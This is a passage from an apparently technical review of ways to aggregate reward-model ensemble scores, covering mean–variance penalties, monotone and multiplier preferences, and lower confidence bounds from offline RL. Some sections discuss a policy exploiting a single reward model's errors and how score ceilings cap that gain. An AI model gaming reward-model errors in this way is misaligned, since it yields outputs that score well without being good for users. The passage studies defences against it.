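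Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also describe which rankings a person with variational preferences is sure of. They call a preference unambiguous if it still holds after both options are mixed with any third option. This happens exactly when the preferred option has at least as high a weighted average under every q in a certain set, which represents the uncertainty the person perceives. If scores can be arbitrarily large and every q has a finite cost, that set contains all possible weights, so a preference is unambiguous exactly when no member scores the preferred option lower than the other.

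### The negative weight in the variance penalty

Mean minus variance satisfies four of the five axioms. It ranks all responses in a consistent order and is continuous. Adding a constant to every score raises it by that constant, and because it is concave, it never ranks a mixture of two equally good responses below them. The only axiom it violates is monotonicity. Maccheroni and colleagues show where this violation enters by writing the score in nearly the same form as a variational preference:

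m − λs² = min over q of { Σ qᵢrᵢ + (n Σ qᵢ² − 1)/(4λ) }.

The weights in this formula must sum to 1 but can be negative. n Σ qᵢ² − 1 is the relative Gini concentration index, which measures how far the weights are from equal. It is zero if every member has a weight of 1/n, and n − 1 if one member has all the weight. A larger λ reduces the penalty on unequal weights, which makes the score more cautious.

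To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to each weight. Since the weights must sum to 1, the derivatives have to equal a common constant μ:

rᵢ + nqᵢ/(2λ) = μ.

Averaging this equation over the members gives μ = m + 1/(2λ), and substituting that value gives

qᵢ = (1/n)(1 − 2λ(rᵢ − m)).

Differentiating the penalised score in the previous section gave these same weights. At these weights, the average score is m − 2λs² and the penalty on the weights is λs², which add up to m − λs².

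For B, with λ = 0.5, the first four members have weights of 0.32 and the fifth has a weight of −0.28, which can't be a probability. The weighted average is 4 × 0.32 − 0.28 × 4 = 0.16, and adding the penalty of 0.72 on these weights gives 0.88. Doubt about which member is right therefore can't explain ranking A above B, because B's expected score is higher by at least 0.1 under every set of probabilities.

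*Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2004) lists the mean–variance preferences of Markowitz and Tobin as a special case of variational preferences, and so does Strzalecki. This classification is correct only within the domain of monotonicity, where all the weights are non-negative and the mean–variance and variational formulas agree.

### Monotone mean–variance preferences

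The obvious repair is to keep the cost and forbid the negative weights. This gives the monotone mean–variance preference of Maccheroni and colleagues:

V(r) = min over q ≥ 0 of { Σ qᵢrᵢ + (n Σ qᵢ² − 1)/(4λ) }.

Members with positive weights still satisfy the derivative condition, and any member whose weight would have been negative gets zero instead. The weights become

qᵢ = (2λ/n) · max(κ − rᵢ, 0),

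where κ is the cut-off at which they sum to 1. In other words, κ solves (1/n) Σ max(κ − rᵢ, 0) = 1/(2λ).

A short procedure finds the cut-off κ. It starts with all the members and sets κ = m + 1/(2λ). It then removes any scores above κ and recalculates κ as the average of the k remaining scores plus n/(2λk), repeating until no remaining score is above κ. For B, the first value is 1.6 + 1 = 2.6. The fifth score is higher, so it is removed, and the new cut-off is 1 + 5/4 = 2.25. The first four members each have a weight of 0.25 and the fifth has none. The weighted average is 1, and adding (5 × 4 × 0.0625 − 1)/2 = 0.125 for the unequal weights gives a score of 1.125.

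Maccheroni and colleagues proved that lowering every score above κ to κ, then calculating mean minus variance as usual, gives the same result. B becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 2.25), where its penalised score peaked at 1.125. If no score is above κ, the result is the ordinary variance-penalised score. The rule also corrects the ranking in the first example in this reference, where the fifth member gave response B a score of 5.4 and the others gave it between 1.0 and 1.3. Truncating at the cut-off for that example, 2.4, raises B's penalised score from 0.55 to 1.27, above A's 0.99.

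Many monotone scores agree with the variance penalty inside its domain of monotonicity, and Maccheroni and colleagues proved that theirs, V, is the lowest. The running example shows why. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 2.25) is inside the domain, so any score that agrees with the variance penalty on the domain must give it 1.125. B is at least as high in every entry, so a monotone score must give B at least 1.125. The general proof applies the same step to every vector inside the domain that lies at or below r in each entry. The highest penalised score among those vectors is V(r), the monotone hull from the previous section.

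The theorem also shows that the monotone version is the best monotone approximation to the variance penalty. It is never lower than the original score, and every other monotone extension is at least as high as it is, so it is the closest at every reward vector. It is therefore the only choice for a developer who accepts mean minus variance inside the domain and wants the most cautious monotone extension outside it.

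Černý and colleagues describe the rule in another way that connects it to the old debate about quadratic utility. For λ = 0.5, ordinary mean minus variance equals the largest value, over all baselines η, of η plus the average of g(rᵢ − η), where g(x) = x − x²/2. This function rises until x = 1 and then falls, so raising a score that is already more than 1 above the baseline counts against the response. The monotone version keeps g at its peak of 1/2 for all larger x. For B, the best baseline is 1.25. The first four scores are 0.25 below it and contribute −0.281 each, and the fifth contributes the maximum, 0.5. The average is −0.125, and adding the baseline gives 1.125 again. David Baron's defence of mean–variance analysis had to rule out payoffs beyond the peak, but the monotone version allows them and gives no extra credit for the excess.

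Removing the negative weights makes an optimizer take more risk. Maccheroni and colleagues proved that an investor who can buy one risky asset never takes a smaller position under the monotone preference than under mean minus variance, and takes a strictly larger one if some outcomes are above the cut-off. In one of their examples, where a second asset offsets most of the first one's risk, the mean–variance investor holds 1.66 times their wealth in the first asset and 1.05 times in the second, while the monotone investor holds 4.30 and 3.04 times. The mean–variance investor gains 16% in the best state and loses 1.7% in the worst, while the monotone investor gains 40% and loses 4.3%. Similarly, a developer who switches to the monotone score without changing λ will penalise every response outside the domain less.

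### Indifference above the cut-off

Once a member's score passes the cut-off, raising it further has no effect. With λ = 0.5, the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1, 2.25), (1, 1, 1, 1, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 100) all score 1.125. Wang and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. They return to the two prospects that pay (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 5) in four equally likely states, with λ = 1. The cut-off for both is 2.5, so both become (1, 2, 2.5, 2.5) and score 1.625. An investor with monotone mean–variance preferences could pick either, but a sensible person who faced the choice many times would always take the second.

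With a finite number of states, a prospect that is strictly better in every state cannot tie, because the proof above shows that its score is higher by at least its smallest lead in any state. Wang and colleagues describe ties as possible even in this case, but the tied prospects in their examples have exactly the same payoff in at least one state. If the first prospect's payoff were 0.1 lower in every state, it would score 1.525, below the other prospect. The original monotone preference therefore never produces a tie under unanimous dominance, where every member scores B strictly higher.

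The objection still applies to weaker forms of dominance, where some members give two responses equal scores and the rest prefer one of them. Exact ties are rare when reward models return decimals, but near-ties are not. If four members score response A 0.001 higher than response B, and the fifth scores A 50 higher when its score for B is already above the cut-off, A's combined score is only 0.001 higher than B's.

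Wang and colleagues remove the indifference by giving every state a minimum weight. Their strictly monotone mean–variance preference, which they revised in April 2026, requires each qᵢ to be at least ζᵢ/n, where each ζᵢ is positive and no greater than 1, and their average is below 1. Raising member i's score by t therefore raises the combined score by at least ζᵢt/n. With ζᵢ = 0.1 for every member of the running example, the fifth member's weight cannot fall below 0.02. At that minimum, each of the others has a weight of 0.245, and B scores 1.06 + 0.101 = 1.161.

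The drawbacks of this version are that the user has to choose ζ in advance, with nothing in the theory to determine its value, and that it agrees with mean minus variance on a smaller domain. The two agree only when no member's score exceeds the mean by more than (1 − ζ)/(2λ). With λ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.1, this limit falls from 1 to 0.9.

The third drawback, which matters most for reward models, is that the combined score now grows without bound as one member's score grows. If four members give a response 1 and the fifth gives it 1 + u, then for any u above 1.125 the combined score is about 1.101 + 0.02u. That response can overtake one that all five members score at 2 if the fifth member scores it at about 46 or more, or about 10.7 or more with ζ = 0.5. A minimum weight therefore brings back part of the mean's weakness against a single badly wrong member. The indifference that Wang and colleagues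 object to prevents this, so it may be an advantage for a developer who fears exploitation of one member.

### Multiplier preferences

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent arrived at a different variational preference in 2001, while studying how to make economic decisions with a model that might be wrong. Their multiplier preference measures the distance between the weights and the reference by relative entropy. With equal reference weights, the cost is

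c(q) = τ Σ qᵢ log(nqᵢ),

where τ > 0 sets how much the decision maker trusts the reference. The minimum has a simple formula. Setting the derivatives equal to a common constant gives

rᵢ + τ(log(nqᵢ) + 1) = μ,

so log qᵢ falls by 1/τ for each unit that rᵢ rises. Making the weights sum to 1 then gives

qᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ).

Substituting these weights back into the objective cancels the terms in rᵢ and leaves

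V(r) = −τ log( (1/n) Σ exp(−rᵢ/τ) ).

Exponentials are always positive, so every member has a positive weight. Raising any member's score therefore raises V, without a cut-off or a minimum weight. The formula is a smooth version of the minimum that approaches the lowest score as τ approaches zero and the mean as τ grows.

For B with τ = 1, the average of exp(−rᵢ) is (4 × 0.3679 + 0.0183)/5 = 0.298, and −log 0.298 is 1.21. The first four members each have a weight of about 0.247, and the fifth has about 0.012. The table compares how the rules score B. The strictly monotone row uses ζ = 0.1.

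| Rule | Weight on each of the first four | Weight on the fifth | Weighted average | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.600 | 0 | 1.600 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.320 | −0.280 | 0.160 | 0.720 | 0.880 |
| Monotone mean–variance, λ = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Strictly monotone mean–variance, λ = 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.020 | 1.060 | 0.101 | 1.161 |
| Multiplier, τ = 1 | 0.247 | 0.012 | 1.037 | 0.174 | 1.211 |

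A scores 0.9 under each of these rules, and all but one of them rank B above A. The weight on the fifth member is also the rate at which the combined score changes when that member's score rises slightly. Training against the variance penalty pushes the fifth score down, the monotone version does not push it either way, and the multiplier score pushes it up very slightly.

### What the variance penalty leaves out

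The multiplier score and the variance penalty are close relatives. A power series for the logarithm of the average exponential gives

V = m − s²/(2τ) + k₃/(6τ²) − k₄/(24τ³) + …,

where k₃, k₄ and so on are the cumulants of the scores, a standard set of statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The mean and the variance are the first two. The third cumulant is the average cubed deviation from the mean, (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − m)³. Stopping after the second term leaves the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ), which is why τ = 1 is the natural counterpart of λ = 0.5.

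Squaring a deviation discards its sign, so the variance treats a score far above the mean the same as one equally far below it. Cubing keeps the sign, so the third cumulant is positive when the outlying scores are high and negative when they are low. B has a third cumulant of (4 × (−0.216) + 13.824)/5 = 2.592, which adds 0.432 to its multiplier score. The mirror image of B, (1, 1, 1, 1, −2), has the same variance but a third cumulant of −2.592. The variance penalty subtracts 0.72 from the mean of both vectors, whereas the multiplier score subtracts 0.39 from B's mean of 1.6 and 0.97 from the mirror image's mean of 0.4. The multiplier score therefore subtracts less than the variance penalty when one member's score is unusually high, and more when one member's score is unusually low.

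Adding the third term to the variance penalty overshoots, however. B's running totals are 0.88 after two terms, 1.31 after three, 1.29 after four, 1.11 after five and 1.23 after six, and they converge slowly to 1.21. When one score among five is higher than the rest, the series converges only if the gap is less than about 3.43τ. B's gap of 3 is just inside this limit, beyond which adding more terms eventually makes the approximation worse. The full formula also levels off as the gap grows, but any finite number of terms is a polynomial in the gap, and a polynomial cannot level off unless it is constant. A developer who wants the multiplier score should therefore calculate it directly, which takes one exponential per member and a logarithm.

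### How much credit one member can give

The differences between the rules become clearer as the fifth member's score rises. In the next table, B's other four scores stay at 1 and the settings are unchanged.

| Fifth member's score for B | Variance penalty | Monotone mean–variance | Strictly monotone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.126 | 1.154 |
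| 4 | 0.880 | 1.125 | 1.161 | 1.211 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 1.125 | 1.201 | 1.221 |
| 10 | −3.680 | 1.125 | 1.281 | 1.223 |
| Limit | minus infinity | 1.125 | infinity | 1.223 |

Monotone mean–variance and multiplier preferences both limit how much one member's high score can raise the combined reward. If n − 1 members give the same score, the remaining member can add at most 1/(4λ(n − 1)) under the first and τ log(n/(n − 1)) under the second. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, these limits are 0.125 and 0.223 for five members, and 0.056 and 0.105 for ten. A policy that exploits the errors of a single reward model can gain no more than this, however large the errors are.

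The variance penalty gives stronger protection than the ceiling, but it causes monotonicity failures. The ceiling gives much of the same protection without them. Neither helps against errors that most of the members share.

### The equivalence with expected utility

Multiplier preferences came out of work on distrust of probabilities, but Strzalecki points out that they can be explained without it. The function −τ log(−x) rises as x rises towards zero, so ranking responses by the multiplier score is the same as ranking them by the average of −exp(−rᵢ/τ). This average is an expected utility with the fixed reference weights and a concave utility function, like that of any risk-averse person. At τ = 1 the averages are about −0.298 for B and −0.407 for A, so B ranks above A, as before.

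Strzalecki illustrates this with two people. One has the utility function −exp(−x) and fully trusts the reference probabilities. The other has the utility function x, so is risk-neutral, but distrusts the probabilities with τ = 1. They make the same choice whenever the only uncertainty is which state is true, as in best-of-n sampling. A developer who uses the multiplier score because nobody knows which member is right will therefore select the same responses as one who is certain that each member has a 1/n probability of being right and dislikes low rewards.

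Strzalecki shows that the two explanations make different predictions once people can also bet at known odds. Suppose winning a bet has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and τ = 1. A bet on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls is worth 0.5. A bet on either colour from the other urn is worth −log((1 + e⁻¹)/2), about 0.38. This difference matches the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment. Someone who maximises expected utility and considers both colours equally likely would value the two bets equally, no matter how concave their utility function.

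Reinforcement learning contains known odds of this kind, because the policy samples its responses at random. For example, with a two-member ensemble and τ = 1, a policy might be equally likely to return a response that both members score at 0 or one that both score at 2. The usual objective averages V over responses and gives this policy a value of 1. A single response that one member scores at 0 and the other at 2 has a V of only 0.57. The objective thus penalises disagreement between members but not the policy's own randomness. Averaging −exp(−rᵢ/τ) over members and responses together would give the two cases equal values. The equivalence is therefore exact for ranking single responses, but not for the training objective.

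Strzalecki's result does not affect monotonicity, since −exp(−r/τ) always rises with r. But it weakens the claim that this formula measures distrust, and it makes τ harder to interpret. For people, Strzalecki proposes estimating the parameter through experiments that compare how much they value bets on the known and unknown urns. A developer can't observe such choices in a reward-model ensemble, so they have to set τ another way, such as by trying several values.

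Monotone mean–variance preferences do not reduce to expected utility, and as a result, the score a member gives to both of two responses can determine which one ranks first. Suppose there are three members and λ = 0.5. The first two members score one response at 0 and 1, and the other at 0.4 and 0.4. The third gives both responses the same score. If that score is 0, the second response wins by 0.249 to 0.222. If it is 10, the first response wins by 0.667 to 0.650. This cannot happen under the multiplier score, because the third member adds the same amount to both averages.

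## The case for keeping the variance penalty

A developer can accept that monotone scores exist and still keep the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues derive the multiplier score for reward models and plot a case where the variance penalty fails, but still recommend the penalty for small ensembles. The general defence is that mean minus variance approximates a monotone score well under the conditions in which developers use it.

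### Gaussian rewards

Hahami and colleagues replace the single score of a response with a probability distribution p over the rewards it might deserve. An adversary, like Nature in the variational formula, can swap p for another distribution, with a penalty of β times the relative entropy between them. The resulting score, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], is the multiplier score with τ = β, averaged over p instead of over the members.

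The same framework also has a Bayesian derivation, which leads to β log E[exp(r/β)] and raises the score of a response whose reward is uncertain. The penalty in this framework therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty alone.

If p is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean m and variance s², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the multiplier score is exactly

m − s²/(2β).

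For Gaussian rewards, the multiplier score equals the variance-penalised score with λ = 1/(2β), however large the variance is. The multiplier score is monotone, so the variance-penalised score cannot violate monotonicity when comparing two Gaussian rewards.

The same conclusion follows from a direct argument. Suppose the rewards of A and B are jointly Gaussian. B's reward minus A's is then also Gaussian, so it can be certain to be positive only if its variance is zero. B can therefore beat A with certainty only by a fixed margin, which leaves the variance unchanged and raises the penalised score by that margin. Even if the rewards are only individually Gaussian, their variances must be equal when B is certain to be at least as good as A, because the wider of two bell curves has more probability far out in both tails.

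This case for the variance penalty requires every option's reward to be Gaussian. Suppose B's reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and A's reward is 0.01 less than B's but capped at 0.89. B's reward is always higher, but at λ = 0.5 A scores about −0.47 and B scores −0.5, so A ranks first.

Small samples from a Gaussian can also fall outside the domain of monotonicity. With λ = 0.5, this happens to about 6% of five-score samples when the standard deviation is 0.5, and to about 58% when it is 1. It can happen even when the scores are symmetric. If five members score one response 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its penalised score is 2. If they score a second response 0.9, 1.9, 2.9, 3.6 and 3.6, every member rates it lower than the first, but its penalised score is higher, at about 2.03.

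If the members are only a sample, their agreement does not make B certain to be better. In the running example, the members give B scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4. Under a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, there is a 28% chance that B deserves less than A's 0.9, and a cautious developer who accepted that model could reasonably choose A. But these five scores are poor evidence for a Gaussian, because their skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation) is 1.5, the highest value that any five numbers can have.

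The Gaussian argument is strongest for reward models that define a distribution over rewards. Hahami and colleagues point to Bayesian last-layer methods, which treat only the weights of the final scoring layer as uncertain. Each response's reward is a weighted sum of those weights, so if the weights have a Gaussian distribution, the rewards are jointly Gaussian. The developer can then compute the mean and variance directly, without sampling ensemble members.

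### Small disagreements

Economists often treat mean minus variance as an approximation to some other preference. In the classic version, due to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, an expected-utility maximiser would swap a small gamble for a sure amount roughly equal to the gamble's mean minus half its variance times a coefficient of risk aversion.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, extended this approximation to people who do not know which probability model is right. They used the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, in which a person works out the expected utility under each candidate model and then averages the results after applying a second function. If that function is concave, the person dislikes not knowing the model. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *Robust Mean-Variance Approximations*, give the result in a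 form equivalent to

m − (a/2) · (total variance) − ((b − a)/2) · (variance across models of the expected payoff),

where a measures aversion to risk and b measures aversion to uncertainty about the model. The second variance has its own coefficient, so the formula can penalise disagreement between models more heavily than randomness that all the models predict.

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a distribution of annotators' ratings instead of a single score. For the first response, every member predicts that half the annotators will give it 0 and half will give it 2. For the second, half the members predict that every annotator will give it 0, and the other half predict that every annotator will give it 2. Both have a mean of 1 and a total variance of 1. The members agree about the first response, which scores 1 − a/2, and disagree about the second, which scores 1 − b/2.

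Ordinary reward models return one number per response, so all the variance is between models. The two penalties then merge into (b/2)s², which is the usual variance penalty with λ = b/2. This gives the penalty a clearer meaning, because λ is now half the developer's aversion to not knowing which model is right.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that every monotone criterion that is smooth enough has a similar approximation, made up of a mean, a variance term for risk and a second quadratic term for ambiguity. If a gamble's deviations from a constant are multiplied by t, the approximation error shrinks faster than t² as t approaches zero. The result does not cover the minimum, because the minimum has kinks where the lowest-scoring member changes.

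The table shows how quickly the approximation gets worse when four members score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it higher, with λ = 0.5 and τ = 1.

| Fifth member's score | Variance-penalised score | Multiplier score | Difference as a share of the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.0528 | 1.0532 | 6% |
| 2.5 | 1.120 | 1.169 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.880 | 1.211 | 46% |

When the members nearly agree, each one's weight is close to 1/n, so the approximation is accurate and no failure can occur. The response in the second row is outside the domain of monotonicity because its fifth score is more than 1.25 above the others. The argument therefore applies only when all of a developer's candidates produce disagreements that are small relative to 1/(2λ). Optimization tends to find candidates with larger disagreements, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw disagreement grow during reinforcement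 learning. A variance penalty works against that growth, so we can't determine from theory alone how much real scores will disagree.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also propose using the quadratic formula as a criterion for gambles of any size. They describe it as variational when its ambiguity term is positive, but this is correct only within the domain of monotonicity, as with mean–variance preferences. The theorem about small gambles does not depend on this claim.

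### When both criteria choose the same portfolio

A score can be inaccurate in places and still lead to the right choice. Černý worked out when this is true for investors. The best attainable score under mean minus variance equals the best under the monotone version exactly when the optimal strategy for the matching quadratic utility never produces final wealth above the level where that utility peaks.

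If prices move continuously, this condition always holds. The best holding of risky assets is proportional to the distance between current wealth and the peak, so an investor who trades continuously sells as wealth approaches the peak. Without a jump in prices, wealth never passes the peak, and the monotone correction makes no difference.

An investor who chooses a portfolio once and then holds it cannot adjust in this way. Wang and colleagues find that the optimal portfolios under ordinary, monotone and strictly monotone mean–variance preferences differ significantly in a one-period problem. They attribute the difference to the requirement that the weights stay above their lower limit. If the ordinary solution already meets that requirement in every state, the portfolios are the same. In continuous time, the strictly monotone version matches the other two only under a further condition on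 its minimum weights.

Choosing a response is closer to the one-period problem, because a developer cannot return part of a response as its reward becomes clearer. But an investor can hold any fraction of an asset, so the attainable payoffs form a convex set. If an optimum of the variance-penalised score over that set lies inside the domain of monotonicity, it is also an optimum of the monotone version, because the two concave functions have the same slopes there. This result does not carry over to a list of candidate responses, which is not a convex set. In the running example, the variance penalty selects A, which is inside the domain, while the monotone version selects B. The winning response being inside the domain therefore does not show that the penalty made the right choice.

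### Axioms for mean minus variance

The penalty can also be defended from first principles. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, consider rules C that assign a sure value to every gamble with finite moments, and impose three axioms:

- Certainty: a sure amount x has the value C(x) = x.
- Monotonicity: if X is a mean-preserving spread of Y, meaning that it has the same mean but is more dispersed, then C(X) ≤ C(Y).
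- Additivity: if X and Y are independent, then C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

The only rules that satisfy all three are C(X) = E[X] − k · Var(X), with k at least zero.

The main step in the proof is to add noise. If X and Y have the same mean and X has the smaller variance, some independent gamble Z makes Y + Z a mean-preserving spread of X + Z. The second axiom then gives C(X + Z) ≥ C(Y + Z), and by additivity C(Z) cancels, leaving C(X) ≥ C(Y). C can therefore depend only on the mean and the variance, and additivity makes the penalty proportional to the variance.

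The monotonicity in this list concerns dispersion and does not require a gamble with higher payoffs to rank higher. The usual condition for that is first-order stochastic dominance. X dominates Y if, for every threshold, X is at least as likely to exceed it. Pomatto and colleagues show that the mean is the only rule for C that satisfies certainty, additivity and first-order dominance. When the members have equal weights, unanimous dominance implies first-order dominance. Anyone who wants additivity therefore seems to have to choose between caution and monotonicity.

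For an ensemble, a score can penalize dispersion, respect first-order dominance and be additive all at once. The multiplier score does this. It values a sure amount at that amount and gives more dispersed gambles lower values. It is additive because, when X and Y are independent, the average of exp(−(X + Y)/τ) is the product of the averages of exp(−X/τ) and exp(−Y/τ). The theorems don't rule it out because they cover every gamble with finite moments, including some with tails so heavy that the multiplier score is minus infinity.

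The proofs rely on noise of this kind. In one example from Pomatto and colleagues, a bet wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability. They construct background noise with a standard deviation of $3,525, mostly Gaussian but with heavier tails, such that taking the bet first-order dominates declining it. An ensemble produces a finite list of finite scores, and on such lists the multiplier score satisfies all the axioms. The proofs are therefore no reason to prefer the variance penalty to the multiplier score.

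Additivity is also less useful here than it looks, because the same members score every prompt and their errors may not be independent. If the errors were independent, a developer could penalise responses to separate prompts one at a time and add the results. But suppose two members give 0 and 2 to a response to one prompt, and again 0 and 2 to a response to another. The separate variances add up to 2, while the members' totals, 0 and 4, have a variance of 4.

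### What five members can estimate

Hahami and colleagues recommend that developers drop the higher cumulants and use the mean minus the variance over 2β by default. They argue that a few ensemble members provide little information about a distribution's third and fourth cumulants, and that even the variance is hard to estimate. For K draws from a Gaussian, the standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)) of the true value, which is 100% for three members, about 71% for five and about 47% for ten.

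In their own figure, ten reward models score a suspect response. Eight give it a high reward and two flag it as bad. The variance-penalised score stays close to the multiplier score while β is large, but as β falls, it drops below the lowest score in the ensemble, to a value that they say "no distribution supported on the ensemble can justify".

In an example with invented scores, eight members give the response 1, two give it 0, and the variance uses divisor n.

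| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Variance-penalised score | Multiplier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −0.80 | 0.08 |

At β = 0.05, a response that all ten members score at −0.5 would rank above this one, although even the two critical members score this one 0.5 higher.

Small values of β are common in practice. Hahami and colleagues use one β for both the adversary's cost and the KL penalty in training, which gives them a λ that needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and that they set them equal for simplicity. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in PPO, the rule gives λ = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in best-of-n sampling. Response B in the running example would then score −70.4, compared with 1.002 under the multiplier formula. A developer who follows the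 recommendation should therefore set the adversary's coefficient separately.

The 71% error is a weak reason to prefer the variance penalty, because the penalty keeps the term that has this error. If the true variance is 1.44 and λ is 0.5, the penalty should be 0.72, but its standard error with five members is about 0.51. The multiplier formula uses the same five scores and doesn't require separate estimates of the higher cumulants.

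Hahami and colleagues raise two objections to calculating that average directly. One is that a single low score can dominate it when β is small. This is a fair concern when the gap between that score and the others is moderate. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, one low score among five reduces the multiplier score more than the variance-penalised score until the gap reaches about 7.2. Beyond that, it reduces the variance-penalised score more, because the variance penalty grows with the square of the gap.

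Errors across all the members' scores also affect the variance-penalised score more than the multiplier score. Raising every member's score by 0.1 raises the multiplier score by 0.1, and the multiplier score is monotone, so errors of at most 0.1 in each member's score can change it by at most 0.1. The variance-penalised score has no such guarantee. If the first four members' scores for B fall by 0.1 and the fifth rises by 0.1, B's variance-penalised score drops by about 0.16, and the possible change increases as the members' scores spread out.

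Their other objection is that the direct calculation gives scores that are too high on average. A small ensemble will often miss the lowest rewards a response might deserve, and the multiplier formula uses only the ensemble's scores. This is the better argument for the variance penalty, which uses the spread of those scores to allow for rewards lower than any member's score. On this view, a score below the minimum is not absurd in itself, because the members are a sample and the true distribution may extend lower.

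However, the allowance depends on the assumption of symmetry. In the running example, the whole spread comes from one member's high score, and the penalty treats that score as evidence that B might deserve far less than 1. In the ten-member figure, the scores form two clusters, which a bell curve describes badly. Hahami and colleagues infer from the penalty's success in earlier experiments that real ensembles are "reasonably symmetric and unimodal", but they report no measurements of their own. They also suggest that a freely tuned λ may have compensated for poorly calibrated variances, which would explain that success without symmetry.

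One proposal for heavy-tailed distributions is to average only the lowest scores, a measure known as conditional value at risk. With five ensemble members, a developer might average the two lowest scores. This measure is monotone and gives B a value of 1, but it leaves out the other three scores.

With λ = 1/(2β), the penalized reward is monotone for every response that no member scores more than β above the mean, so the default is safe for these responses. For other responses, Hahami and colleagues give a monotone formula that uses the same scores, and the case for the variance penalty there depends on believing that the rewards are close to Gaussian.

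## The case for a lower confidence bound

Variational preferences and the variance penalty both rank reward vectors. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning instead assume that each response has one true reward that nobody observes. They estimate it with the mean of the members' scores and subtract the penalty to allow for the estimate's error. The combined score is then a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward probably reaches or exceeds. It should be judged by how often the true reward does so and by how much reward a developer gives up by relying on the bound.

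### What a valid bound guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with an algorithm that must choose one of several actions from a fixed record of noisy rewards. If the noise has variance 1 and the record contains N observations of an action, their average has variance 1/N, so the averages for rarely tried actions are the most likely to be far too high. If 100 actions are each tried once and all have a true reward of zero, the highest recorded reward will be about 2.5 on average. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation, because the choice and the error depend on the same data. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness when it picks the response that a reward model overrates most.

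A lower bound removes this part of the loss. Let r*(y) be the true reward of response y, and suppose that L(y) ≤ r*(y) for every candidate. If ŷ is the candidate with the highest L and y* is the one with the highest true reward, then

r*(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*).

The loss from choosing ŷ is therefore at most r*(y*) − L(y*). If L is an estimate minus a penalty Γ, and the estimate is always within Γ of the truth, the loss is at most 2Γ(y*). This bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best response, y*, so large errors on other responses don't increase it. An algorithm that maximises the estimate alone can lose as much as Γ(y*) + Γ(ŷ), and its choice ŷ may be the most uncertain candidate.

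Jin and colleagues prove the same result for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action. Its loss is at most twice the optimal policy's expected total penalty. The theorem requires the penalty to cover the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ. It also requires the record to come from the environment in which the policy will act. For a reward model, the annotators' choices must therefore reflect the same true reward that will apply to new responses.

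On this view, ranking a unanimously dominated response first can be reasonable. In the running example, every member gives A 0.9, while B's scores have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If one standard deviation bounds the error, A is worth exactly 0.9 and B is worth between 0.4 and 2.8. Choosing A therefore guarantees 0.9, while choosing B guarantees only 0.4. The guarantee holds whether or not the score is monotone, provided the error bound is valid.

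### Whether an ensemble's spread is a valid bound

The penalties in the offline theory measure how much data the estimate rests on. When rewards are linear in a vector of features φ, Jin and colleagues use

Γ = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded data. The penalty is large if the features point in a direction that the data rarely cover. If every action has its own separate feature, it reduces to β/√(N + 1). Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than theirs in this setting, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

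*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a sharper penalty for problems with finitely many states and actions. The penalty is proportional to a standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. This standard deviation measures randomness in rewards and in the next state, so the penalty differs from an ensemble penalty despite its similar form. Training more reward models on the same comparisons adds ensemble members but no observations, so it does not increase the divisor.

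Learning the reward from human choices makes a valid penalty harder to find. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) explains that errors in the learned reward carry over into planning. It still derives a penalty under which the loss shrinks as the inverse square root of the amount of data, but it does so by analyzing the estimation error, as in the earlier theory.

An ensemble could reproduce such a penalty if each member were a linear model fitted by least squares to the same data with freshly drawn label noise. The standard deviation of the members' predictions would then be proportional to √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ is now the plain sum. Coste and colleagues varied only the random seed, so there is no reason to expect their ensemble's spread to reflect the error caused by noisy labels.

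*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* avoids these problems by assuming that each estimated reward is the true reward plus Gaussian noise with mean zero, independent across responses and with known variance. In a simulated choice among three responses, training on the estimates alone produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time. Taking the variances into account reduced this to 0.15%. The paper also proves, under the same assumptions, that a variance-aware policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to be worse than the starting policy.

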